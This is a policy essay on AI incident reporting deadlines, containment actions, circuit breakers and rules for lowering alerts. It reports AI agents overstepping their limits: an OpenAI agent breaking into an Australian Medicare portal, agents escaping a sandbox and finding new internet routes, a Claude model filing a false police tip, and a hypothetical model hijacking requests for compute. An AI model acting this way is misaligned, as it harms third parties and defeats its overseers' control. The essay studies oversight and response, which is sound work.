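European reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes them as depending on severity. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The shorter deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity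 make some sense if the aim is to stop harm that is still spreading, since a power failure or cyberattack can affect more people every hour.

New York's form will cover the same four things as California's, in nearly identical words, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York's rules on follow-up and closure may well be similar.

### When the clock starts

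New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than Europe's five days for a cybersecurity breach, but it may not be stricter in practice. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, and a company can take a long time to determine that.

Suppose an AI company sees strange traffic on day 0 and traces it to its own model on day 3, but its lawyers don't agree until day 24 that the event meets the legal definition. If the event counts as a cybersecurity breach in Europe and as a reportable incident in New York and California, the European report is due on day 8 and New York's on day 27. California's is due on day 18 if "discovering" an incident means learning the facts, or on day 39 if it means deciding that the facts meet the definition.

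The deadline for an urgent alert is better counted from when a company becomes aware of the incident, because companies then gain no time from a slow legal review. The drawback is that authorities receive more mistaken reports and companies have to put unfinished findings in writing. Two legal assurances make this less risky for companies. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that in New York, companies can qualify a report by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled.

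All three clocks start only once the company has found something, so a developer that never searches its old records may never have to report what is in them. The EU Code partly addresses this weakness by requiring companies to look for incidents, including in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for outsiders to report them.

### How a report is closed

Under the EU Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The definition does not require evidence that the measures worked, and the Code does not mention approval by the AI Office. In effect, the company decides when its four-weekly updates end and when the 60 days for its final report begin.

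The AI Office can still ask for the company's records of key decisions about risk, so it could challenge a decision to close an incident too early. But it would have to notice the problem first, and the detailed final report may arrive two months after the company has stopped sending updates. A simple improvement would be for the company to keep sending updates until the AI Office has acknowledged the final report.

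In California the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53's reporting section does not describe what ends a case. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, but nothing in that section requires a correction, even if the report blamed a faulty test and the real cause was the model. Neither regime covers the company's internal alert state, which the company can lower before reporting anything.

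### Who hears from the regulator

Reporting to a regulator does not automatically warn anyone else. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include other developers or foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information once a year from January 2027. If a developer reports a new way for agents to escape in February 2027, other companies may first read about it in January 2028, in a report that doesn't name the model. Secrecy could keep attackers from learning the same trick, but a confidential warning to other developers' security teams would carry much less of that risk than a detailed public report.

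The person whose system an agent has entered might not find out about the incident either. Neither SB 53's reporting section nor Commitment 9 requires the developer to tell the affected party, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take the affected party to find out when only the developer knows.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to another. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

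The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the first notification came on the same date and criticising the delay.

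The email came 83 days after the break-in on either country's calendar. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese used the American date for the break-in. Counting from that date to the Australian date for the email gives 84 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The split is approximate because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August.

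OpenAI needed some of the 29 days to establish what the agent had done, and could then tell Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. But the agency could have closed the hole without knowing that. A two-line warning on 12 August, with details to follow, would have been more useful than a thorough email four weeks later.

The email then went to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, so whoever sorted the inbox may have taken it for an ordinary bug report. Staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later, in a daily sweep on Friday afternoon. They started checking it on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday.

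The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying then that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information.

Services Australia's staff were right to treat the email as a technical fault to verify, but they needed to tell other people at the same time that a foreign company's AI agent had entered a government system. The agency could have passed the alert upwards on Friday and waited until Tuesday to set its level. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

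### The false police tip

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website at 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The model claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched a description. According to an ABC News account in The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

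The Philadelphia police website's filter classed the AI model's false homicide tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, stopped the test and added a check for future ones. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

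| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June (Australian date) | 18 July |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer told the affected party | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time undetected | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| Time unreported | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The two companies' total delays were almost the same. About 89 per cent of Anthropic's delay came before it knew of the incident, so it mostly needed to find the incident sooner. Detection took up to 65 per cent of OpenAI's delay, but the company also went about a month without reporting a breach it knew about.

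Nine days is still a long time for an event like the police tip. The model could do no more damage once Anthropic had stopped the test, but the company could hardly have known that a spam filter had caught the message. Detectives might have been looking for a witness who did not exist, and if so, a phone call on 28 September would have stopped them.

Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified the other agencies whose websites its models had misused. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* reports that the company informed the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, on 9 October. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, wrote that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Anthropic had known for 11 days by then. California's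 SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents, so a developer could comply with it and still report much later than the spokesman demanded.

### What the deadlines would have changed

Neither case fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and neither model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The police tip would probably not be serious enough for the EU Code either. The Medicare break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, although it happened in Australia and involved an internal agent.

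If the European deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and someone there would have had to think to contact the Australian government. Anthropic would have had until 3 October to report under a five-day rule and until 13 October under California's 15-day rule.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a company discovers an incident. Even if both companies had called the affected party as soon as they found out, the Medicare breach could have gone unreported for up to 54 days and the police tip for up to 72. Shortening the delay before discovery means searching agents' records sooner or giving agents less freedom on other people's websites.

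### A coordinator between companies and governments

OpenAI had to choose whom to write to in Australia, and picked an inbox that staff checked once a day. A coordinator is a body that takes reports from all developers and knows which office should get each one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a coordinator as the first layer of a two-layer system modelled on banking supervision. The second layer is a set of safety requirements that rise and fall with the risk.

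The model comes from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators had focused on whether each bank was sound and had overlooked risks that built up across many banks at once. Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same gap. If a trick for getting past one company's safeguards also works on similar systems elsewhere, it may spread before any company has finished its internal review.

The system is for AI that developers use internally, which is often more capable than what they sell and less regulated. A report moves through it in three steps:

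1. A finder, such as a company's testers, an outside researcher or a government evaluator, sends a structured report. It may concern a dangerous ability, signs of loss of control, a security breach or a failure of alignment, such as a hidden backdoor.
2. The coordinator ranks the report by how much damage the system could do, whether the problem is confirmed, and whether similar reports have come from other companies.
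3. A working group of defenders acts on it. There are four groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models.

Each group has plans for cutting off networks, revoking access, disclosing the problem and correcting deployed systems, and it takes extremely severe cases to the US National Security Council. These steps do not include standing down an alert.

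The working groups are supposed to be independent of the companies that report to them. Their members would be government evaluators, outside experts and technical staff on rotation from the companies. Company staff would step aside when their own employer's report came up. Mehta considers this most important for loss of control. Excluding company engineers would make the groups slower and worse informed, because they know the systems best. But an engineer from a rival company may also have an interest in how a report is handled, and the rule on stepping aside does not cover that.

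Mehta suggests that, in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could receive the reports and CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, could assess them. Neither agency has the authority to require them, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

A coordinator might have shortened the Medicare delay at two points. OpenAI could have sent one report to a body it already knew, and that body could have called its Australian counterpart instead of writing to a public inbox. The coordinator would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. It would also become a single point of failure, and a slow coordinator could be worse than none if companies assumed it had told the victim. It would be safer for the developer to warn the affected party directly and copy in the coordinator.

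Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the reports to spy on companies' capabilities, punish firms that had fallen out of favour, or press companies to build in backdoors. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review of decisions to escalate, and an expiry date for the scheme unless lawmakers renew it.

### Buffers that tighten and relax

In the second layer of Mehta's scheme, AI developers would need bigger safety buffers for riskier systems, just as banks must hold more capital when they take bigger risks. A bigger buffer would mean more testing, more outside audits, tighter network isolation or slower deployment. Three measures would determine the buffer's size.

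The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with a C of 100 units, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.05, because only one team uses it, has an ECAR of 4. If the company connects it to most of its systems and R rises to 0.5, ECAR rises to 40.

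A model in a perfect sandbox has an R of zero, so its ECAR is also zero. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a sandbox and would have scored very low until they escaped. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a small minimum R for highly capable models, but after July 2026 that minimum should probably not be very small.

The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. In Mehta's provisional figures, full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1 and ordinary outside access a weight of 0.2, so 500 hours by a fully independent team with ordinary access count as 100. The third measure, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

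The buffers also tighten when capabilities surge across the industry and relax when progress slows, and the coordinator explains its decisions publicly. A dangerous test result can tighten controls at once, while the basic level follows measurements over weeks to a few quarters. Controls can therefore tighten faster than they relax, which has much the same effect as hysteresis.

However, the industry can slow down without anyone fixing a particular fault. A model's score can also fall when the model hasn't changed, because A and R compare it with the most advanced models. If another company releases an agent twice as autonomous, the A of the model in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and its ECAR from 40 to 20. A buffer set after an incident should therefore stay in place until someone has dealt with the cause, whatever happens to the index.

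Mehta acknowledges most of the limits of the comparison with banks. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but they have no equivalent way to check an AI model's abilities. Markets do not continuously reprice an AI company's safety, and no central bank can step in once a misaligned system has spread. The figures could give false assurance, and developers would have reasons to pick flattering values for A and R. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables, outside audits and practice exercises, but the paper reports no trial, so there is no evidence yet that the figures track danger.

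### Inside a government

A government that receives an alert has to recognise it, get it to someone with enough authority, and act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons.

To detect emergencies, they recommend regular interviews with AI companies' employees, auditors inside the companies, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees might have warned the government but did not know whom to contact. To pass the alert upwards, they want an AI emergency unit that would alert national security advisers. Departments would then follow plans written beforehand for specific scenarios, with a clear division of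 work and regular drills.

The Medicare case fits this division quite well. Services Australia had round-the-clock security analysts, and they confirmed the fault within a few working days of seeing the email. Escalation was the weak point. The people responsible for national cybersecurity and AI safety heard about the fault more than a week late. A hotline would have helped only if OpenAI had known the number and thought the matter urgent enough to call.

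Like The Future Society, Wasil and colleagues recommend triggers for activating an emergency plan, but the recommendation does not extend to ending one.

China added AI to its national emergency planning when it revised its general emergency response plan in 2025. A national plan can establish who is in charge within the country, but it does not give foreign governments a point of contact.

### Across borders

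Under the International Health Regulations, every country names an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any time. There is no such list of contacts for AI incidents. Mehta proposes a coordinator in each major jurisdiction, all using the same report format and recognising one another's work, much as national banking supervisors apply common standards without a global regulator.

The United States and China have made a narrower start. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The two governments use different names for the dialogue, and their next exchange is due by November.

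A channel like this works only if both sides agree on what to send through it. The eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues could serve as a first list. Each government also has reasons to hold back. For example, a warning that an American model has escaped reveals something about what American models can do, and China may suspect that the escape was a deliberate attack. China may also suspect an attack if the United States stays silent and the model turns up in Chinese systems before any warning.

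The same channel has to carry corrections. If Washington warned Beijing about a runaway agent at an American company and found an hour later that the company's engineers had misread a log, Chinese operators might already have disconnected their networks. They would then have to decide whether to believe an all-clear from the government whose company had caused the alarm.

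## What each alert state sets in motion, and what can be undone

Most of the harm from a false alarm, and most of the benefit from a true one, comes from what people do in response. An operator who disconnects a network after a mistaken warning loses service even if the correction arrives within the hour. A company that moves from level 1 to level 2 changes only a label unless someone does something differently.

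People may also be less willing to raise an alert level if the actions attached to it are expensive. Suppose an incident would do $100 million of damage, and a company could prevent all of it by either filtering the model's outputs for $10,000 or shutting the model down for $10 million. On average, the filter is worth using if the chance of a real incident is above 0.01 per cent, but the shutdown only if it is above 10 per cent. If the company's only raised level requires a shutdown, a responder who puts the chance at 5 per cent has good reason to do nothing. If a lower level required only the filter, she could act at once.

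Making an action cheaper has a similar effect. If backup systems cut the cost of the shutdown to $2 million, it becomes worthwhile at 2 per cent. Gruetzemacher applies the same reasoning to governments. Leaders are more likely to order drastic containment if they know that secure food supplies and backup power would help society survive it.

### The actions open to a developer

The usual list of actions goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes that developers prepare ways to restrict a model that customers are already using. A developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what it can do, or what they may use it for. It can also shut the model down, or combine several of these measures. The paper recommends a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

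The table adds closer monitoring and halting a training run. The times are rough estimates for the technical work alone.

| Action | Main cost | Time to reverse | What nobody can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Staff time and more false alarms | Minutes | The privacy of conversations that staff have read |
| Limits on users or functions | Lost service, including for innocent users | Minutes to hours | Work that those users could not do |
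| Withdrawal of tools or network access | Agents cannot finish many of their tasks | Minutes, or hours if staff must issue new credentials | Missed deadlines, and some half-finished tasks |
| Return to an earlier model | Weaker performance, and faults in software built for the newer model | Hours to days | Work that failed on the older model |
| Halting a training run | Idle computers and a later release | Hours, if there is a recent saved copy | Training since that copy, and the lost time |
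| Shutdown | Loss of every service that depends on the model | Hours to days, or never if staff delete every copy | Harm to people who depended on it |

The order is approximate, partly because the actions burden different people. Halting a training run may cost a developer millions without affecting customers. Going back to an earlier model may cost the developer little but break thousands of customers' programs. A company left to itself may prefer the action that burdens others.

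Closer monitoring is easy to start, but it doesn't stop anything, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that too much data wears out security teams. The developer can stop some activity by blocking particular accounts, or everybody except an approved list. The approved list is useful when nobody knows who the attackers are, because hospitals and emergency services can keep their access. But attackers could break into the approved accounts, and in one of the paper's invented scenarios the company decides against keeping any approved customers for that reason.

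A limit that takes a minute to remove can still stay in place for a long time. In another scenario, a company finds people using its model to run agents that are destabilising a small country's government. It cuts the number of prompts most customers can send per hour, and keeps the limit for several months while it identifies the attackers and adds safeguards. An estimate of how quickly the company can reverse an action should include the time needed for this investigation, which will often take longer than the technical work.

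Withdrawing tools is especially useful against agents, since a model that can only answer questions cannot break into a server by itself. The developer can stop an agent from browsing the web, running other programs or setting itself new sub-goals. Doing this halfway through a task will probably leave some work half-done. For example, an agent that has moved half of a customer's files to a new folder may leave the customer with two incomplete folders.

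Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions when nobody is sure which ones have it. The older model may also lack features that customers now rely on. For example, if it can process only half as much text at a time, a program that sends it long contracts will fail.

A halted training run can continue from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the company saves one every six hours, it loses at most six hours of completed training, plus the time spent waiting. But checkpoints also preserve faults. If the dangerous behaviour began three days before anyone noticed it, staff may have to go back to a copy from before then and lose three days' work.

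Shutdown can mean that the developer withdraws the model from sale, cuts the power to the machines that run it, bans its return until an independent review approves it, or destroys it along with the associated data. Only destruction is meant to be permanent. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, so neither had many customers who depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models built into many other products, where a sudden loss of service could even cause deaths.

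They recommend agreeing on a fallback with safety-critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also recommend that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service include exceptions. Otherwise the company could come under pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid breaking the contract.

### What companies have used since 2023

*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents involving models already in use. The best-documented actions since then have mostly concerned models inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials after the break-in at its package store, and in September Anthropic stopped the test that had produced the false police tip.

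The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's September pause in training also covered internal inference (running the models for the company's own use). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI barred internet access when training resumed on 1 October. It had replaced the pause with a less disruptive precaution instead of dropping all its precautions at once.

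*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. That is a good reason to reduce the training progress and computing time lost in each pause, for instance by saving checkpoints more often and planning other work for the idle computers.

### What the actions cannot reach

All of these actions depend on the developer controlling the model. Neilon points out that they barely work, if at all, on a model whose weights anyone can download. The same is true of stolen weights, because shutting down the developer's copy doesn't stop the thief's.

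A developer also cannot recall what a model has already told someone. If a user has obtained and circulated the design of a pathogen, blocking the account will not remove the design from other people's computers. O'Brien and colleagues still recommend wider restrictions in that case, because the restrictions may stop the next person from getting a similar design. They favour automatic action where a delay of seconds could cause irreversible harm, for example when a model is about to send out dangerous instructions or its weights are leaving the company.

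A company can let many more people take an action if it is easy to undo. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to pause production. An AI company could let any engineer disconnect an agent for an hour, but require two senior people to approve deleting it.

### Circuit breakers and escalatory measures

The right action also depends on why people have lost control. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents because cutting the connections between the AI systems involved stops the process. He recommends escalatory measures against a hostile system because it adapts to whatever people do. Leaders authorise these measures step by step and relax them only after verification.

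He divides containment into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to about one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI designed to counter the hostile system | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
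| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Most of a developer's own actions are Class 0. Class 1 actions require governments or infrastructure operators, and Class 2 actions could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Although the table includes accidental Class 2 incidents, Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be disastrous. He makes an exception when people may have lost the ability to act manually, but even then the threshold would have to be extreme.

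Under his rule for choosing a class, the damage needed to justify it should roughly equal the damage the containment would do. The rule works better if leaders count the damage they can still prevent. Suppose closing a network would cost $10 billion, and a runaway system has done $1 billion of damage but will probably do another $50 billion by tomorrow. Waiting until the damage reached $10 billion would waste most of the benefit of closing the network.

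Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect agents if it is compromised. A developer could do this by giving each agent a network pass that expires after a minute unless a monitor renews it. An agent that disabled the monitor would lose its own connection. If the monitor instead had to send a command to cut the agent off, disabling the monitor would leave the agent connected. With expiring passes, however, a bug in the monitor or an outside attack on it can take the whole service down. Customers who cannot tolerate an outage need a fallback.

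An automatic breaker also has to measure the right thing. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts giving customers answers unrelated to their questions, in about 15 per cent of cases at first and about 30 per cent an hour later. A breaker cuts off most customers when 3 per cent of answers are marked unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because software uses the rest. If the 3 per cent is a share of all answers, and people mark only these bad ones, they can mark at most 1.5 per cent in the first hour, so the breaker doesn't act until nearly a third of the answers are bad.

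### When nobody knows which kind it is

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how to tell an accident from a hostile system during detection. In the scenario with the unrelated answers, the security team first concludes that somebody has hacked the service. It later finds that the model itself was hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. Responders who saw only the bad answers might also have suspected an ordinary software fault.

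| What is really happening | Responders assume an accident | Responders assume a hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A short interruption | A long outage, and more damage if approvals are slow |
| Hostile system | The system gets its access back and may have learnt what triggers the breaker | The measures stay until someone verifies that it is safe |

If staff mistake an accident for hostility, the service can stay off while they search for hidden copies that do not exist, and they may never be able to prove that there are none. Requiring authorisation for each step can also make the response too slow. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. If three managers had each needed 20 minutes to approve the next step, the full loss would have occurred before the last approval.

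If responders mistake a hostile system for an accident and restore its access, the system may copy itself elsewhere, which can cause irreversible harm. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which an escaped system is capable but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Gentle first steps might waste that window, so responders who suspect such an escape should be able to start with a complete disconnection.

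OpenAI's agents in July did not fit neatly into either category. Responders closed the weaknesses in the package store, but the agents found another way onto the internet the day after testing resumed. This does not mean they were hostile to OpenAI, since an agent trying hard to complete a task may also work around obstacles. It is therefore more useful for responders to ask whether a system adapts to restrictions than what it intends, and they can check its logs for evidence. They should keep the measures in place if the system tried a second route after losing the first. An absence of further attempts is weaker evidence that the measures can be lifted, because the system may only be waiting.

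For both kinds of incident, the first action is often to cut the system off. The difference between them matters mainly when someone wants to reconnect it. A breaker can therefore trip automatically but stay tripped, so staff have time to investigate before resetting it.

Latching makes accidental trips more disruptive. Suppose a company's breaker trips 100 times a year, 99 of them by accident. Each interruption lasts 15 minutes with an automatic reset, or four hours if a person has to investigate. Latching then adds about 371 hours of accidental interruptions a year to avoid automatically releasing one hostile system. That is probably worthwhile if each trip stops only a single coding agent. If each trip interrupts a hospital's service, the company needs a way to isolate the agent without stopping everything else.

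### How stock-market halts end

American stock exchanges have used automatic trading halts since 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current rules measure how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, made these rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

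| Fall in the index | What happens | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later | The clock, followed by a reopening auction |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later | The clock, followed by a reopening auction |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | The next trading day |

A smaller breaker pauses trading in a single share, much as a company might isolate one agent. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, it trips when the share's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds, and the pause lasts five minutes.

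Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday and drops to 4,650 at 10 a.m. Trading stops, and the exchanges can start to reopen at 10.15 even if the index is still 7 per cent down and nobody has shown that the reason for the fall has gone away. If the index then recovers to 4,700 and drops to 4,640, trading continues, because each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, according to an earlier SEC notice. The next halt comes at 4,350, and at 4,000 trading ends for the day. The once-a-day rule keeps trading from flickering on and off around a threshold, as hysteresis would, but doesn't need a separate threshold for reopening.

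When the 15 minutes are over, the exchanges restart trading through auctions, which collect buyers' and sellers' orders and find a price for each share. The 7 per cent halt happened four times in March 2020, and each time all the shares in the index had reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending.

The index fell further after all four halts, reaching lows between 8.01 and 12.18 per cent below the previous close. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive, partly because three of the halts came near the start of the day, when prices usually move most, but it concluded that the halts had caused no apparent harm. The halts are therefore good evidence that an automatic stop and restart can work smoothly, but much weaker evidence that a pause solves the underlying problem.

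A halt in share trading can end after a fixed time because it only has to give people time to read the news, reconsider and place new orders. Prices on the exchanges cannot fall further while they do so. There may also be nothing to repair, since shares are sometimes worth less than they were the day before. If 15 minutes is too short, trading halts again when the fall reaches 13 per cent.

A 15-minute halt does not fix a faulty AI agent. If the agent has left a copy on someone else's server, the copy can keep working during the halt, and a hostile agent may use the time to prepare. A timed halt may be enough when the problem is a temporary overload, such as thousands of agents repeating the same failed request, because the backlog can clear. Two agents that keep triggering orders from each other will probably start again after the halt unless somebody changes one of them.

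The exchanges originally set their thresholds in points, and a fall of 250 points was about 12 per cent of the main index in 1988 but only 4.5 per cent by 1996. An AI company that sets its breaker at ten blocked break-out attempts an hour will have the same problem when it runs ten times as many agents. The exchanges must now analyse every market-wide halt within six months, and they also review any fall of more than 5 per cent, which is in effect a near miss.

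An AI company could borrow the once-a-day rule too. For minor faults that show no sign of adaptation, the first trip of the day could reset after 15 minutes, and a second could stay tripped until a person has found the cause. A loop between two agents would then cause one needless restart instead of dozens.

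## How an alert is lowered

A breaker that stays tripped until someone finds the cause still needs a rule for what that person must establish before resetting it. AI companies and researchers have published few such rules, but older alert systems have used most of the possible kinds.

| Rule | The alert comes down when | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger cleared | The condition that raised it no longer holds | The precautions are hiding the problem, or the state flickers |
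| Fixed time | A set period has passed | The period ends before anyone has fixed the fault |
| Listed conditions | Staff have met every condition on a list | One condition is impossible to prove, or the list omits the real cause |
| Decision by an authority | A named person or body judges that it is safe | The decision-maker puts it off, or gives in to pressure |
| Expiry | The end date arrives and nobody has renewed the alert | Renewal becomes routine, or nobody is there to renew it |

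The first rule is especially weak when the alert comes with strong precautions. Suppose a company raises its alert level because agents have connected to forbidden websites, and the new level cuts off their network access, so the connections stop within a minute. If the company then lowers the level because the trigger has cleared, the agents regain access while the fault remains. Lowering the level after a fixed time has the same weakness unless the problem clears by itself, as it may during a 15-minute trading halt on a stock exchange.

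*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has one of the more specific lists of conditions for resuming a system that has acted faster than its overseers could follow and has caused losses. The operator must halt the system and, before it resumes, audit everything it did while oversight was inadequate, repair the harm, and change the design so that the same gap in oversight cannot recur. If a company can no longer shut a system down or return to an earlier version because too much depends on it, the company must restore that ability before the system takes any more safety-relevant actions.

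These conditions are stricter than the EU Code, under which a company can treat an incident as resolved once it has adopted corrective measures. They may also take a long time to meet. A thousand agents that each take one action a second produce 3.6 million actions in an hour, and an automated reviewer that checks 100 a second would need ten hours to check them all. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a design change that closes one gap may leave a similar one open.

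A company can combine the rules, for example by requiring that a minimum time pass and a list be completed before a named person may lower the level. The decision then doesn't depend on a single weak rule.

### Thresholds that flicker

Measurements often hover around a threshold before they settle. The table shows how three rules respond to an invented count of blocked break-out attempts over ten hours. All three raise the alert when the count reaches ten. The first lowers it as soon as the count falls below ten, the second lowers it only when the count falls below three, and the third keeps it raised until a person lowers it.

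| Hour | Attempts | One threshold | Two thresholds | Latching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 11 | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| 3 | 9 | Normal | Raised | Raised |
| 4 | 12 | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| 5 | 8 | Normal | Raised | Raised |
| 6 | 10 | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| 7 | 7 | Normal | Raised | Raised |
| 8 | 5 | Normal | Raised | Raised |
| 9 | 2 | Normal | Normal | Raised |
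| 10 | 1 | Normal | Normal | Raised |

With one threshold, the alert state changes six times, and staff reconnect the agents three times in six hours. With two thresholds (hysteresis), it changes only twice, but the alert lasts seven hours instead of three.

Hysteresis can also keep an alert active indefinitely. If the company's agents make about four harmless attempts an hour on an ordinary day, the count may never fall below the lower threshold of three. That threshold has to be above the normal background rate.

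A latching alert is better when the count has fallen and nobody knows why. Nuclear reactors have an emergency shutdown called a SCRAM, which Gruetzemacher groups with circuit breakers designed for quick reset. The shutdown is quick, but people must check the plant before restarting it, and they can miss things. On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure. Staff restarted the reactor, and three days later the automatic system failed again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told plants to show how they would analyse every unplanned shutdown and decide whether a restart was safe. A company that uses latching alerts therefore also needs to require an investigation before anyone resets them.

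### What quiet days prove

After a few days on alert, the main evidence that the threat has gone is often that nothing has happened. The value of this evidence depends on how likely the monitor was to notice a threat that was still there.

Let p be the probability, before the quiet days, that the threat persists. Let d be the chance that the monitor would catch a persisting threat on any given day, and n the number of quiet days. The probability q that the threat is still there afterwards comes from Bayes' rule:

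q = p(1 − d)^n ÷ [p(1 − d)^n + (1 − p)]

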